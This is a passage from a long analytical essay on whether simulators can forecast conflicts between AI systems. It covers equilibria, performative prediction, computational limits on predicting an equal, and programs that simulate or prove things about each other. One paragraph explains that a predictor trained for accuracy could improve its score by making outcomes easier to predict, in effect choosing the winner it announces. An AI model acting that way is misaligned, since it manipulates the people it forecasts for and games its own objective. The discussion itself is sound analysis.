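How often the attacker wins can differ from the forecast of 0.48 if both sides stray from the equilibrium odds. Each side is indifferent at those odds, so it neither loses nor gains by following them. An attacker that reads the forecast might strike North every time, and it would still win with probability 0.48 if the defender kept to its own odds. But if the defender also began guarding the North every time, the attacker's chance would fall to 0.3. The side that does worse could have prevented this on its own by keeping to its odds, so a side that asks for a better settlement than 0.48 implies is counting on its opponent to be careless.

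The value is also only as accurate as the numbers in the table. Brown University's *Handout 4 for Zero Sum Games* uses a version of the Holmes story in which the boat from Canterbury reaches Europe only half the time. Solving that version gives Holmes a one in three chance of escaping to Europe. The two sides can disagree about inputs like the boat's chance of success, but once they agree on them, the value is fixed.

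### Three true forecasts of one conflict

None of this protects the simulator when both sides can lose. Suppose two armies face each other over a region worth 100, and each can hold back or escalate. The table gives the first side's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second side holds back | Second side escalates |
|---|---|---|
| First side holds back | 50, 50 | 20, 80 |
| First side escalates | 80, 20 | 0, 0 |

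This escalation game has the same structure as Chicken, so it has two equilibria in which one side escalates and the other gives way. In a third equilibrium, each side escalates with probability 0.6. Holding back is then worth 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 20 = 32, and escalating is worth 0.4 × 80 = 32, so neither side gains by switching. Both sides holding back, for 50 each, is not a self-consistent forecast, because a side that expected the other to hold back would escalate and get 80.

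The simulator therefore has three self-consistent forecasts to choose from, with payoffs to the two sides of (80, 20), (20, 80) and (32, 32). If it announces that the first side will escalate and the second will give way, the second side does best to give way, because escalating would leave it with nothing. The first side then does best to escalate. If the simulator announced the reverse, that would come true instead. Two rival simulators could contradict each other about the same conflict, and whichever one both sides believed would turn out to be right, so testing them for accuracy could not show which was correct.

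Palacio-Vera finds something similar in large crowds. He calls people "trackers" if they do what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, and "hermits" if they do the opposite, like drivers who avoid a road they expect to be jammed. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster, a correct public prediction can exist even when no correct private one does. The two armies are more like hermits, since each wants to do the opposite of the other. But a forecast about them can also fulfil itself, because it can give each named army a different role, which a forecast about a crowd of drivers usually can't do.

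Guarantees don't always settle the matter either. In the two-front game, the attacker can guarantee a 0.48 chance of winning and the defender 0.52. These add up to 1, so nothing is left over. In the escalation game, the most either side can guarantee itself is 20, by holding back. The two guarantees account for 40 of the 100, and what happens to the other 60 depends on what each side expects of the other.

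The forecast of 32,32 treats the sides alike, but 36 percent of the time both escalate and get nothing. It is also fragile, because if a rumour puts the first side's chance of escalating at 61 percent instead of 60, the second side does best to hold back, and then the first does best to escalate every time. A fairer option is for the simulator to toss a coin in public and announce one of the two lopsided forecasts. Each side then expects 50, and they never both escalate. Both sides might well accept this, but the simulator would be allocating the region rather than predicting who would have got it.

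Control of the simulator is now worth up to 60 to each side, the difference between 80 and 20. A side can also try to make one forecast true before anyone runs the simulator. Clifton describes how this can be dangerous in Chicken, where each driver has a reason to be the first to throw the steering wheel out of the window, as long as the other can see it, but they crash if both do so at once.

### How much destruction is too much?

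In the two-front game, each side loses 10 from fighting wherever the armies go, so the choice of front is constant-sum. Real losses, however, vary with how the sides fight. Suppose the fighting is more destructive when the attack meets the defending army, so that each side loses an extra amount. If surrender is ruled out, the equilibria change as follows.

| Extra loss to each side when the armies meet | Attacker's chance of winning in equilibrium |
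|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 0.476 |
| 50 | 0.60 |
| 70 | 0.60, 0.90 or 0.52 |

An extra loss of 20 from a battle makes the game general-sum but hardly changes the answer. If the extra loss is above 40, the defender would rather lose the South than fight there. It always guards the North and the attacker always goes South, so a forecast of definite moves stays true when both sides know it. If the extra loss is above 60, the defender would rather avoid the attack wherever it comes. The game then has three equilibria, the same problem as in the escalation game. The attacker takes an unguarded South in one and an unguarded North in another, and both sides randomize in the third.

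In this example, there are several verdicts only when each side's losses from a battle would exceed 70, for a total well above the 100 they are fighting for. The thresholds depend on the numbers in the table and would differ in another war. But the pattern suggests that the result for constant-sum games should hold roughly when the sides have already committed to fight and the remaining choices, such as where to attack or which code to use, mainly affect who wins. It is a poor guide to brinkmanship, where the main question is who will back down to avoid a disaster. The simulator is most likely to find several verdicts in conflicts that could ruin both sides, which are also the ones where a simulated settlement would prevent the most damage.

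### Can a theory choose between them?

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to remove this ambiguity in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), which aims to pick exactly one equilibrium for every game. Their theory favours an equilibrium that is better for both sides than another. That criterion doesn't help in the escalation game, where each side prefers a different equilibrium. Their other main criterion, risk dominance, favours the equilibrium that the sides would lose more by departing from.

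When each side has two moves, the test multiplies what each would lose by departing alone from an equilibrium. If the first side escalates and the second gives way, the first would lose 30 by holding back (80 − 50) and the second would lose 20 by escalating (20 − 0), so the product is 600. The opposite equilibrium also scores 600. Because the two tie and the theory has to treat identical positions alike, it selects the mixed equilibrium, which is worth 32 to each side. A simulator could report that the sides are evenly matched and divide the region equally, giving each 50 without a fight.

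Now suppose the first side gets −1 instead of 0 from mutual escalation. If the second side escalates, the first would lose 21 by escalating too, and the product rises to 21 × 30 = 630. The theory selects the equilibrium in which only the second side escalates, so the first side gets 20. If instead the second side is the one that gets −1, the first gets 80. A one-point change in the payoff from a disaster that neither side intends moves the first side's share from 50 to 20 or 80. Each side would then have a strong reason to make the disaster look slightly less painful for itself.

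Harsanyi and Selten's theory can single out one forecast, but that forecast isn't necessarily the one that would have come true without a simulator. Two armies that had never heard of the theory might follow another rule, and Clifton notes that players who aim for different equilibria may end up crashing. If both armies agree in advance to use the theory, its forecast will be self-consistent, but the same would be true if they agreed that whichever side comes first in the alphabet gets its way. The theory is better than the alphabet because it accounts for what each side stands to lose. That may be a good reason to adopt it by treaty, though the simulator would then be applying a rule of arbitration.

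### Learning the forecast by trial

A simulator that knows both sides' payoffs can calculate an equilibrium. One that doesn't know them might publish a forecast, see what happens, correct it and try again. Machine learning systems often work this way, because their predictions affect the people they describe. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call such predictions performative. A performatively stable model, the machine-learning counterpart of a self-consistent forecast, is the best model for the data that appear once people have reacted to it, so retraining on those data leaves it unchanged.

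Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if reactions to the model are weak enough. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) states the condition as ε < γ/β, where ε measures how much the data shift when the model changes a little. γ is the least curvature of the error that the model is trained to minimise, and β limits how fast the slope of that error can change as the model or the data change. If the condition fails, retraining is not guaranteed to converge.

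When the model publishes a single probability and minimises the squared error, γ and β are equal, so ε has to be below 1, meaning that a one-point change in the forecast must move the result by less than a point. In the election example it moves the result by half a point, and a pollster who keeps republishing the last result gets 60, 55, 57.5, 56.25 and so on, approaching 56⅔. Suppose instead that each point above 50 in the poll lowers the candidate's result by a point and a half, and each point below 50 raises it by as much. A poll of 54 would come true, but a pollster who starts from 60 gets 45, then 67.5, then about 34, and ends up alternating between 0 and 100.

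Something similar happens when two opponents react to each other. Suppose the simulator publishes both sides' odds in the two-front game. For each point it overstates the defender's odds of guarding the North, the attacker cuts its odds of striking there by *a* points. For each point it overstates the attacker's odds of striking North, the defender raises its odds of guarding it by *b* points. If the simulator keeps republishing the odds it observes, its errors shrink only if *a* × *b* is less than 1. If the opponents react weakly enough to meet this condition, the published odds settle at 0.4 and 0.7. Opponents that always play an exact best response switch completely from one front to the other at those odds, so no finite *a* or *b* describes them and the simulator never settles.

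Perdomo removes the requirement that reactions be weak or continuous by letting the forecaster randomise over its past forecasting rules, and shows that the average error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after n rounds. His proof covers a single forecaster whose audience always responds to a given forecast with the same probabilities. For several competing predictors, he cites a 2025 paper in which Wang and colleagues show that competing mortgage lenders' models converge to stability without the usual limit on reactions. This is encouraging for simulators that must predict two sides at once, but mortgage lenders aren't trying to falsify the forecast, and the result doesn't cover conflicts in general.

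A stable forecast can still be a poor one. In *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic construct cases in which the only stable model has the largest error of all the available models, when each model's error is measured after people react to it. Perdomo's example with the break at 50 percent shows how this can happen. Forecasts near 50 percent are right on average but give almost no information about any single event. If the forecaster publishes 0 percent, the event happens only 1 percent of the time, so the forecast is slightly wrong but far more useful.

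A system that learns to minimise its errors may learn this on its own. A comment on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a post on the AI safety discussion site Alignment Forum, explains that a predictor can improve its score either by being more accurate or by making the outcome easier to predict. Under the mixed forecast in the escalation game, even the most likely outcome, mutual escalation, happens only 36 percent of the time. If the simulator instead announces that one side will escalate and the other will give way, and both believe it, its forecast is always right. Training a simulator for accuracy would therefore push it towards announcing a winner, and which winner it announces could depend only on where its training started.

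## How much computation does it take to simulate an equal?

The contrary program D can be predicted by running it until it finishes, but that takes slightly more computation than D uses. An AI system facing an equally powerful rival may have no extra computation available. Whether it can still simulate the rival depends on how much computation a faithful prediction takes and how many times it has to repeat that prediction.

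### A contrary program with a time limit

D defeats one predictor. A small change gives a single program that defeats every predictor that uses less than a certain amount of computation. Let E be an attacking program that receives the text of a predictor before it moves. E runs the predictor for up to T steps to predict which front E will strike in this same situation. If the predictor answers in time, E strikes the other front. Otherwise, E strikes North.

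E always moves, because it stops waiting after T steps. Any predictor that answers within T steps is wrong about E when E receives that predictor's text. Scriven wanted an avoider that escapes every predictor, and E escapes all those that answer within T steps. E could realistically have the predictor's text in a settlement, since both sides know which simulator they have agreed on.

E needs extra computing time to do this, because running a program from its text is slower than running it directly. On a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, the slowdown grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. If T is 10^15, that logarithm is about 50, so E needs about 50 times as many steps as the predictors it defeats, up to a constant factor.

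Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the general result, the time hierarchy theorem, in 1965. Its modern form concerns yes-or-no questions, such as whether E strikes North on a given input. Let f(n) be a time limit for inputs of length n that a program can count out for itself. Then some program can always answer a certain question in time proportional to f(n) × log f(n), but no program whose running time grows more slowly than f(n) can always answer it. On models closer to ordinary computers, a constant multiple of f(n) is enough time.

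So no predictor with clearly less computing time than its opponents can be right about all of them. An agent with much more time than its opponent can predict it by running its program to the end. Equals fall between these two cases. If the attacker and the defender each have 10^15 steps, and running a program from its text is 50 times slower than running it directly, the defender can simulate only the first 2 percent of the attacker's computation. The front the attacker would choose at that point may well differ from its final choice.

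### Opponents that are easier to predict

The theorem is about the worst case, because E is designed to defeat predictors and most opponents aren't. Imagine an attacker that spends 10^15 steps studying maps but struck the front with the better road in 90 of its last 100 campaigns. Anyone who looks at the roads can predict it nine times in ten with almost no computation. A statistical model trained on its past campaigns might find the same pattern on its own. The risk is that the attacker learns about the model and takes the worse road instead.

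The simulator can also predict how often E wins instead of which move E makes. The defender in the two-front game can't work out E's move in time, but it doesn't need to, because E wins with probability 0.48 however much computing power E has, as long as the defender keeps to its equilibrium odds. *Growth of Strategy Sets* contains a similar result for games that two players repeat many times. A player with a short memory can guarantee its minimax payoff, the amount it can secure in a single round whatever the other side does, even against an opponent that remembers everything. The number of past rounds it remembers only has to grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number played, so it doubles between the thousandth round and the millionth.

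However, even a coarse question can take a lot of computation to answer. Chess programs find strong moves within seconds, yet nobody has worked out whether White wins with perfect play. Forecasting a match between two particular players is much easier because they have a record of past games, which two AI systems that have never fought each other lack.

Stephen Wolfram has made the stronger conjecture that a great many processes, including some that follow very simple rules, are computationally irreducible. A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find out how it ends with less computing than the process itself uses. The time hierarchy theorem proves that some problems have no large shortcut, but it doesn't establish whether predicting a war or an AI system is usually one of them. Even if Wolfram is right about the details of a war, the odds of victory might still be easy to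 estimate, just as we can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule.

### When the opponent simulates back

Simulating a reactive opponent takes more computation if the opponent is also simulating its rival. Suppose each side has 10 possible plans, and measure computation in runs, each of which simulates a war between two given plans. A side that reasons to depth 1 assumes its opponent will follow a fixed plan and tries its own 10 plans against it, which takes 10 runs. A side that reasons to depth 2 assumes its opponent reasons to depth 1, and so on.

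The computation needed for a deeper simulation depends mostly on whether the opponent can see the simulating side's plan. If it can't, its choice is the same whichever of the 10 plans the simulating side is considering, so one prediction of the opponent is enough for all of them, and depth k takes 10 × k runs. If the opponent sees the plan and reacts to it, the simulating side has to predict the opponent separately for each plan. Each of those predictions requires 10 more at the next level, so depth k takes 10 + 10² + … + 10^k runs.

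| Depth of reasoning | Runs if the opponent can't see the plan | Runs if the opponent reads the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 110 |
| 3 | 30 | 1,110 |
| 5 | 50 | 111,110 |
| 10 | 100 | 11,111,111,110 |

At one run per second, the last figure in the table comes to about 350 years. With only two plans each, as in the two-front game, depth 10 takes 20 runs if the opponent guesses what its rival is thinking and 2,046 if it reads its rival's program. Simulating the first kind of opponent is therefore practical, but simulating the second soon becomes impractical as the depth grows, unless a program can cut the nesting short.

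Slow emulation also limits how deeply simulations can be nested. If each layer takes 50 steps to run one step of the layer inside it, an agent with 10^15 steps can fit eight layers, and the innermost agent has about 25 steps to plan its war. Greater depth doesn't necessarily improve the forecast either, because forecasts of definite moves in the two-front game cycle as depth increases.

### How many runs does a verdict need?

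One run of a simulated war produces one winner, so the simulator has to repeat the run with different weather, luck and random choices by each side to estimate the probability of winning. The usual formula for the number of runs is 1.96² × p(1 − p)/e², where p is the probability, e is the margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95 percent confidence. The number is largest when p is one half, and for a margin of 0.05 it is then 3.84 × 0.25/0.0025, or about 385 runs.

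The sides may not need that much precision. In the two-front game, fighting is worth 38 to the attacker and 42 to the defender, so both gain from any settlement that gives the attacker between 38 and 58 of the 100. An estimate within 0.10 of the true 0.48 is enough, which takes 97 runs. If fighting reduced each side's payoff by only 1 instead of 10, the estimate would have to be within 0.01, which takes about 9,600 runs. The number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the square of this reduction, so the most destructive wars require the least precision. If such a war has several equilibria, though, no number of runs can determine which one the sides will play.

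If the sides accept Clifton's arrangement, in which the winner of a single simulated war takes everything, they need only one run instead of the 385 needed to estimate p. But one side ends up with nothing, so a side that dislikes risk might give up a good deal to have the other 384 runs.

More runs reduce only random error. If the simulator is wrong about how well the defender's troops fight at night, all 385 runs will contain the same mistake, and their close agreement will make the result look more reliable than it is.

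### Pooling the computers

An obvious reply is that two sides that don't fight can pool the computers each had set aside for planning and running the war, and use them for the simulator.

The reply works better than one might expect. The race that Lewis and Richardson described, over whether the predictor or the avoider finishes first, matters only if the avoider is going to act at some point. In a settlement, the real armies wait for the simulation's result, so a war that would have taken a month of computing can take a year to simulate. The delay is a drawback, but it doesn't make the prediction impossible. The simulator also doesn't have to emulate the two sides, because each can run its own program on its own machines, sealed off from the outside, and send its moves to a shared model of the battlefield. Apart from the battlefield model, one simulated war takes as much computing as the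 real one would have.

More than one run is harder to justify. Suppose each side would lose 10 by fighting, and computing accounts for 1 of that 10. One full-scale run then uses up 2 between them. Ten runs use up 20, which is everything they save by not fighting, and the estimate would still have a margin of error of 0.31. If a single run decides who gets the whole prize, it uses up 2 and leaves them 18 better off than a war. With these figures this lottery is the only sensible option, and an estimate from hundreds of runs makes sense only if computing is a tiny part of what the sides would lose in a war.

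The sides could instead give each simulated army 1/385 of its real thinking time, so that 385 runs take as much computation as one run at full thinking time. But the simulations would then show a war between two much hastier opponents. A side that is better mainly because it plans further ahead would lose its advantage in the simulations and have good reason to reject the result.

Pooling also helps only if the simulated sides can't use the pool. The combined machines have more computing time than either side would have had in a war, so they can predict both. If a simulated attacker may consult the combined machines, or learn their prediction before it moves, it has as much computing power as the simulator and can do what E does. The sides therefore have to agree to predict a war in which each has only its own computers.

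### When owning the code is not enough

Once both programs are fixed, the simulator can find the outcome by running them against each other. With a reactive opponent, it also has to work out what one side would do after reading the other's program. This is easy in a single round of the two-front game, but it can be impossible in a conflict with many rounds.

Having an opponent's code often helps a great deal. In *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, Fortnow and Whang studied the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. One opponent in the paper works like a combination lock. It defects until the player makes a particular sequence of moves, then cooperates for as long as the player defects.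 If the sequence is 20 moves long, a player may need about a million rounds to find it without the opponent's code, but only 20 with it.

Knoblauch (1994), in *Computable Strategies for Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, constructed a different kind of opponent. It is an ordinary program and has a best response, but no program can play it. Dargaj and Simonsen (2020), in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies*, give a version of the construction that also works in the two-front game, provided the armies repeat the game forever and each side wants the best average result.

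The construction begins with a numbered list of all possible programs. The defender normally guards the South, so an attacker that strikes North wins with probability 0.9. Every tenth round is a test. In test t, the attacker must strike North if program t, given its own number as input, stops and outputs 0, and South if it stops with any other output. If the program never stops, either strike is correct. The defender doesn't know the answers in advance, but it keeps running all the programs a little further. If it discovers that the attacker gave a wrong answer, it guards the North forever, and the attacker then wins at most 60 percent of the time.

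No program can answer every test correctly. An attacker that did would win at least 83 percent of the time, since its chance of winning would be 0.9 in nine rounds out of ten and at least 0.2 in the tenth. If such a program existed, we could use it to write another that takes the number of a test and outputs 1 if the answer is North and 0 if it is South. This new program would also be on the list, say as number k. If it outputs 0 in test k, the right answer was North and it should have output 1. If it outputs 1, the right answer was South and it should have output 0. So every attacking program fails some test and averages at most 0.6 from then on, even if it has the defender's complete code. The attacker has to answer each test immediately, while the defender has unlimited time to check.

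Fortnow and Whang showed that such an opponent can be fast and the loss large. Their program for the prisoner's dilemma runs in polynomial time, so its computing time per round grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of rounds played. It divides the game into phases, each twice as long as the one before, and assigns each phase a program from the list and a number of steps. If that program, in exactly that many steps, would have made the same move that the player made in a certain earlier round, the opponent defects for the whole phase. Any program that plays against it will be assigned to phases again and again. A player whose moves no program could reproduce would average 4. Each phase is about as long as all the earlier ones together, so one phase of defection pulls the player's average down to about (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5.

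In both of these examples, each player wants the best long-run average payoff. Nachbar and Zame (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, found the same problem in a large class of games where later rounds count for less. They had hoped that Turing machines would remove a difficulty with simpler machines called finite automata. For any automaton, another automaton can play a best response to it, but there may be no automaton that can find that response. A Turing machine can find it, but if the opponent may also be a Turing machine, there may be no best response that any machine can play.

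Dargaj and Simonsen worked out exactly which two-player games have this problem when players care about their long-run average payoff. Their test starts with the most a player can earn against the non-random move that hurts it most. If the player can ever earn more than that, the other side has a program with no computable best response. In the two-front game, the attacker can get 0.6 against a defender that guards the North and 0.9 against one that guards the South, so the problem occurs. Rock-paper-scissors is an exception, because a player that knows the opponent's next move can always win, which leaves the opponent no way to reward or punish it. The player only has to run the opponent's code one round ahead and play the winning move, which takes hardly more computation than the opponent uses.

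In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't, a player can even win without seeing the opponent's code. Fortnow and Whang describe a program that goes through a list of all polynomial-time opponents, assuming it faces the first and moving to the next whenever it loses a round. It eventually reaches the right one and wins every round after that, though the list may be extremely long. If the opponent instead picks its program at random from a list of simple automata, finding the best response can take more than polynomial time, though it becomes easier when the length of the list is known in advance. *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (Zhu and Lin, 2026) discusses the same kind of difficulty for opponents that mix strategies with a fixed amount of memory.

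A player may have no reason to use such a strategy. The defender in my example gives the attacker a 0.9 chance in most rounds, when randomising would hold that chance to 0.48. According to *Discounted Repeated Games Having Computable Strategies with No Computable Best Response* (2022), a strategy like this matters only if it belongs to a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies that remains an equilibrium after any sequence of moves, because otherwise a rational player wouldn't choose it. Dargaj and Simonsen found that such a strategy can belong to one exactly when the repeated game has an equilibrium that gives the player more than it could get against the other side's most harmful non-random move. No constant-sum game meets this condition, because any gain above that level would leave the other side with less than it can secure for itself.

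The escalation game does meet this condition. Both sides can hold back forever and get 50 each per round, as long as each threatens to escalate permanently if the other doesn't. The second side can then test the first in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, too rarely to affect the average. If the first side answers a test wrongly, the second escalates in every later round, and the first can then get at most 20 per round, by holding back. The second side can ask questions that no program can always answer correctly, so any program playing the first side eventually fails, and the second side then gets 80 per round instead of 50.

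These results have limits. Dargaj and Simonsen consider only strategies without randomisation and leave the others for future work. More importantly, real conflicts end. If a war has a known last round, a program that has the other side's code can always find a best response by trying every sequence of moves against it. With two moves per round, though, 50 rounds already give about 10^15 sequences. The attacker could avoid most of this work by running the defender's checks itself, but before each test it would have to finish calculations that the defender can spread over the rest of the war. A known last round therefore makes it possible to compute a best response, but doing so may take far more computing at the critical moment than the opponent needs to run its own code.

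## What happens when two programs simulate each other?

In the last section, one side read its opponent's code and looked for the best reply. If both sides do this, and each predicts the other by running its program, they may never move.

Suppose the attacker in the two-front game runs the defender's program to learn which front it will guard, then strikes the other one. The defender runs the attacker's program and guards whichever front it strikes. The attacker's program starts the defender's, which starts a copy of the attacker's, and so on. Each copy waits for the one inside it to finish, and none ever does. A faster computer would not help, because it would only start the copies sooner. The same thing happens without hostility, as when two programs each try to copy the other's move.

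### Programs that compare their texts

Game theorists study these situations as program games. Each player submits a program, which receives the text of the other player's program and then chooses a move. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 4 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects), but played only once. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so without programs the only equilibrium is for both to defect.

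In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz showed how two programs can cooperate without running each other. His program compares the opponent's text with its own, cooperates if they are identical and defects if they aren't. If both players submit it, both get 3. A player who submits anything else against it gets at most 1. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) credits J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee with the same idea in the 1980s.

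Tennenholtz also proved the general theorem that program equilibria can produce any payoffs the players could reach by picking their moves independently, as long as each player gets at least the minimax payoff it can secure for itself. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) use this theorem as their standard of comparison in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*.

In the two-front game the theorem adds no new payoffs, because every program equilibrium gives the attacker the game's value of 0.48. In the escalation game, each side can guarantee itself only 20 of the 100. Both sides can submit a program that holds back against an identical text and escalates against any other. Each then gets 50, and neither gains by switching, because a side that submits anything else gets at most 20. Holding back was not an equilibrium when the armies couldn't read each other's programs. But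 80-20 splits in either side's favor are also program equilibria, as are many splits in between, so a simulator that has to name the one correct outcome has more candidates than before.

Cooperation based on comparing texts is also fragile. If one player adds a comment to its program, the two programs defect against each other, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs. Barasz and colleagues warn that a population of such programs would split into cliques that defect against one another. Rival states that build their AI systems separately could hardly expect the texts to match.

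### Stopping at random

Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a way for programs to run each other and still finish. His program for the prisoner's dilemma is short:

```
with probability 0.05:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    run the opponent's program against this one
    make the move it makes
```

Any small probability ε works in place of 0.05. When two copies of the program meet, each copy in the chain has a 5 percent chance of ending it by cooperating. On average, 1/ε = 20 programs run, counting the outermost one. The chain exceeds 100 programs about 0.6 percent of the time, and the chance that it never ends is zero.

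In the last section, nesting was slow because each layer emulated the one inside it at a fiftieth of the speed. Here, a program can have the computer run its opponent's text and wait for the answer, as ordinary software does when it calls a subroutine. Each program also runs its opponent only once, so twenty nested programs take roughly twenty times as long as one.

The copy that ends the chain of simulations cooperates. The copy simulating it then cooperates too, and so does each copy outside that one, up to the real programs. The two programs therefore always cooperate, even though each has only a one-in-twenty chance of cooperating unconditionally.

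Neither player gains by submitting a different program, assuming that program can't tell a simulated run from the real one. In this game, each player gets 1, plus 3 if the other cooperates, minus 1 for cooperating. Suppose a player submits a program that cooperates with probability c against Oesterheld's. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability 0.05 + 0.95c, so the player expects 1 + 3 × (0.05 + 0.95c) − c = 1.15 + 1.85c. This is largest when c is 1, where it equals 3. A player who always defects expects only 1.15.

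Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. The layers of simulation take the place of the rounds. He shows how the same method turns other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs that play a single round.

A program that simulates its opponent treats opponents that behave alike the same way even if their texts differ, whereas Tennenholtz's program would punish those differences. Cooper and colleagues add that a program can run an opponent that nobody can interpret, such as a large neural network.

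### What random stopping can and cannot enforce

Oesterheld's program may never finish when there are three players. Suppose each program stops with probability ε and otherwise simulates both of the others. If ε is below one half, new simulations start faster than existing ones stop, and Cooper and colleagues show that the chance of ever finishing is at most ε/(1 − ε), which is about 5 percent when ε = 0.05.

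In their own version, each program sets its simulation depth before simulating. It reads a list of random numbers and counts how many come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it moves without simulating. Otherwise it runs the programs on the same list with some of the beginning cut off, so each simulated program has a lower count and the recursion has to end. The number of simulations still grows exponentially with depth, but most are duplicates, so a program that stores and reuses its results finishes in a manageable time on average. Each program also receives a whole history of earlier moves instead of just the last one.

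If all the programs read the same public list of random numbers, Cooper and colleagues recover almost all of Tennenholtz's theorem. Their programs can enforce any payoffs the players could reach together, including by tossing a shared coin, as long as each player gets strictly more than its minimax payoff.

Programs can enforce less when they use separate random numbers, even between two players. Suppose the first player has $3 and can keep it or send it to the second. If sent, the money doubles to $6, and the second player either returns $4 or keeps everything. The first player might run the second's program once and send the money if the simulated run returns $4. But if the second player's program keeps everything a quarter of the time, it passes this test three times in four, and the second player then gets an average of 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = $3. The second player's overall average is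 $2.25, more than the $2 from always returning $4.

Cooper and colleagues prove that their randomly stopped programs can't sustain a fair exchange in this game without shared random numbers, but a different pair of programs can. The second player's program simply returns the money. The first player's program runs it twice, with separate random draws, and sends the money only if both runs return $4. A program that cheated a quarter of the time would now pass the test only 56 percent of the time, and the second player would expect about $1.69. Running the opponent twice is safe here only because the second player's program doesn't simulate anything.

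Their example with three pirates and 30 pieces of gold shows a limit that no such trick removes. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who runs off alone gets 14 and the others get nothing. The other two can prevent this if both hire lawyers, since then everyone gets 9 whatever the third pirate does. But suppose one pirate submits a program that runs off three times in four. If the other two learn about this only through separate simulations, each hires lawyers at most three times in four, and both do so only 56 percent of the time. The first pirate then gets 10.75 on average, more than the 10 from cooperating. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared random numbers, no programs that learn about each other only by running each other can keep all three pirates cooperating.

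Two sides that have agreed on a simulator should also find it easy to agree on a public source of random numbers. The impossibility results therefore seem to threaten a simulated settlement less than the freedom the programs' designers still have does.

### A definite outcome that is not the right one

If two of Oesterheld's programs defected when they stopped, instead of cooperating, they would always defect, for the same reason that the originals always cooperate. Random stopping guarantees an outcome, but the outcome can depend entirely on a move that the programs make without having predicted anything.

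In the two-front game, each program chooses North with probability ε. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program and plays the best response to the move that program returns. The table shows each side's move by how many nested simulations it runs before one of them stops.

| Nested simulations | Attacker strikes | Defender guards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | North | North |
| 1 | South | North |
| 2 | South | South |
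| 3 | North | South |
| 4 | North | North |

These are the same moves, in the same order, as those behind the four published forecasts that went in a circle. The chain of simulations goes around the circle and stops at a random point. When ε is small, it is about equally likely to stop at any point, so each side chooses North about half the time.

Let s = 1 − ε be the probability that a program simulates its opponent, and let d be the probability that the defender guards the North. The attacker strikes North unless it simulates the defender and finds it guarding the North, so it strikes North with probability 1 − s × d. The defender guards the North when it doesn't simulate or when it sees a simulated attack there, so d = ε + s × (1 − s × d). Solving this gives d = 1/(1 + s²), which tends to one half as ε shrinks, as does the attacker's probability of striking North. When each side chooses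 North half the time, the attacker wins with probability (0.3 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.2)/4 = 0.50.

So both sides could calculate the outcome beforehand. But the defender can limit any attacker to the game's value of 0.48 by ignoring simulations and playing its equilibrium odds, so it has no reason to accept a settlement based on 0.50.

A defender that knew the attacker would strike the North and South with equal probability could do even better by always guarding the North, which would cut the attacker's chance of winning to 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.45. The defender would have to make this change in a way the attacker's program couldn't simulate, for example by overruling its own program after the attacker had finished running it. If the attacker's program could simulate the new version, it would strike the South almost every time and win with probability close to 0.6.

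Even a defender that can't hide its program can improve on 0.50. Suppose its program guards the North at random 65 percent of the time. The attacker's program simulates one move and does the opposite, so it strikes North about 35 percent of the time and wins with probability 0.4775. This is slightly below the value of the game because the attacker treats one random move as the defender's whole strategy. So although two programs that simulate and best-respond always finish, they are not a program equilibrium.

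In the escalation game, even the source of the random numbers affects the payoffs. Suppose each army holds back when the chain of simulations stops and otherwise plays its best response to the move it has simulated, which is always the opposite move. With separate random numbers, each side escalates about half the time and has an expected payoff of 37.5. If they use the same list, they stop at the same depth and always make the same move. Half the time both hold back, and half the time both escalate and get nothing, so each has an expected payoff of 25. The armies and the region are the same in both cases, so the difference in a simulator's results would come only from how someone connected the programs.

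### Cooperating because of a proof

A program can also predict its opponent by proving a theorem about it. A simple procedure can check a formal proof line by line, so a program can search for a proof by checking every possible text up to a certain length. Barasz and colleagues describe a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. No opponent can defect while FairBot cooperates, provided that FairBot's proof system proves only true statements.

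Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other, though this isn't obvious. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, which seems to require a proof that the other finds a proof, and so on without end, as in mutual simulation. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what happens when the program gives up after a fixed length of proof. About 95 percent wrongly guessed that the search would fail and the program would defect.

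The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a proof system can prove "if there is a proof of X, then X is true", then it can prove X. Let X be the statement that both programs cooperate. If there is a proof of X, the programs will find it and cooperate, which makes X true. The proof system can prove this from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove X. The programs find that proof and cooperate.

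Critch and colleagues give the idea behind the theorem in four steps:

1. Write a sentence S that says "if S has a proof, then the programs cooperate". Logicians have a standard way to make a sentence refer to itself like this.
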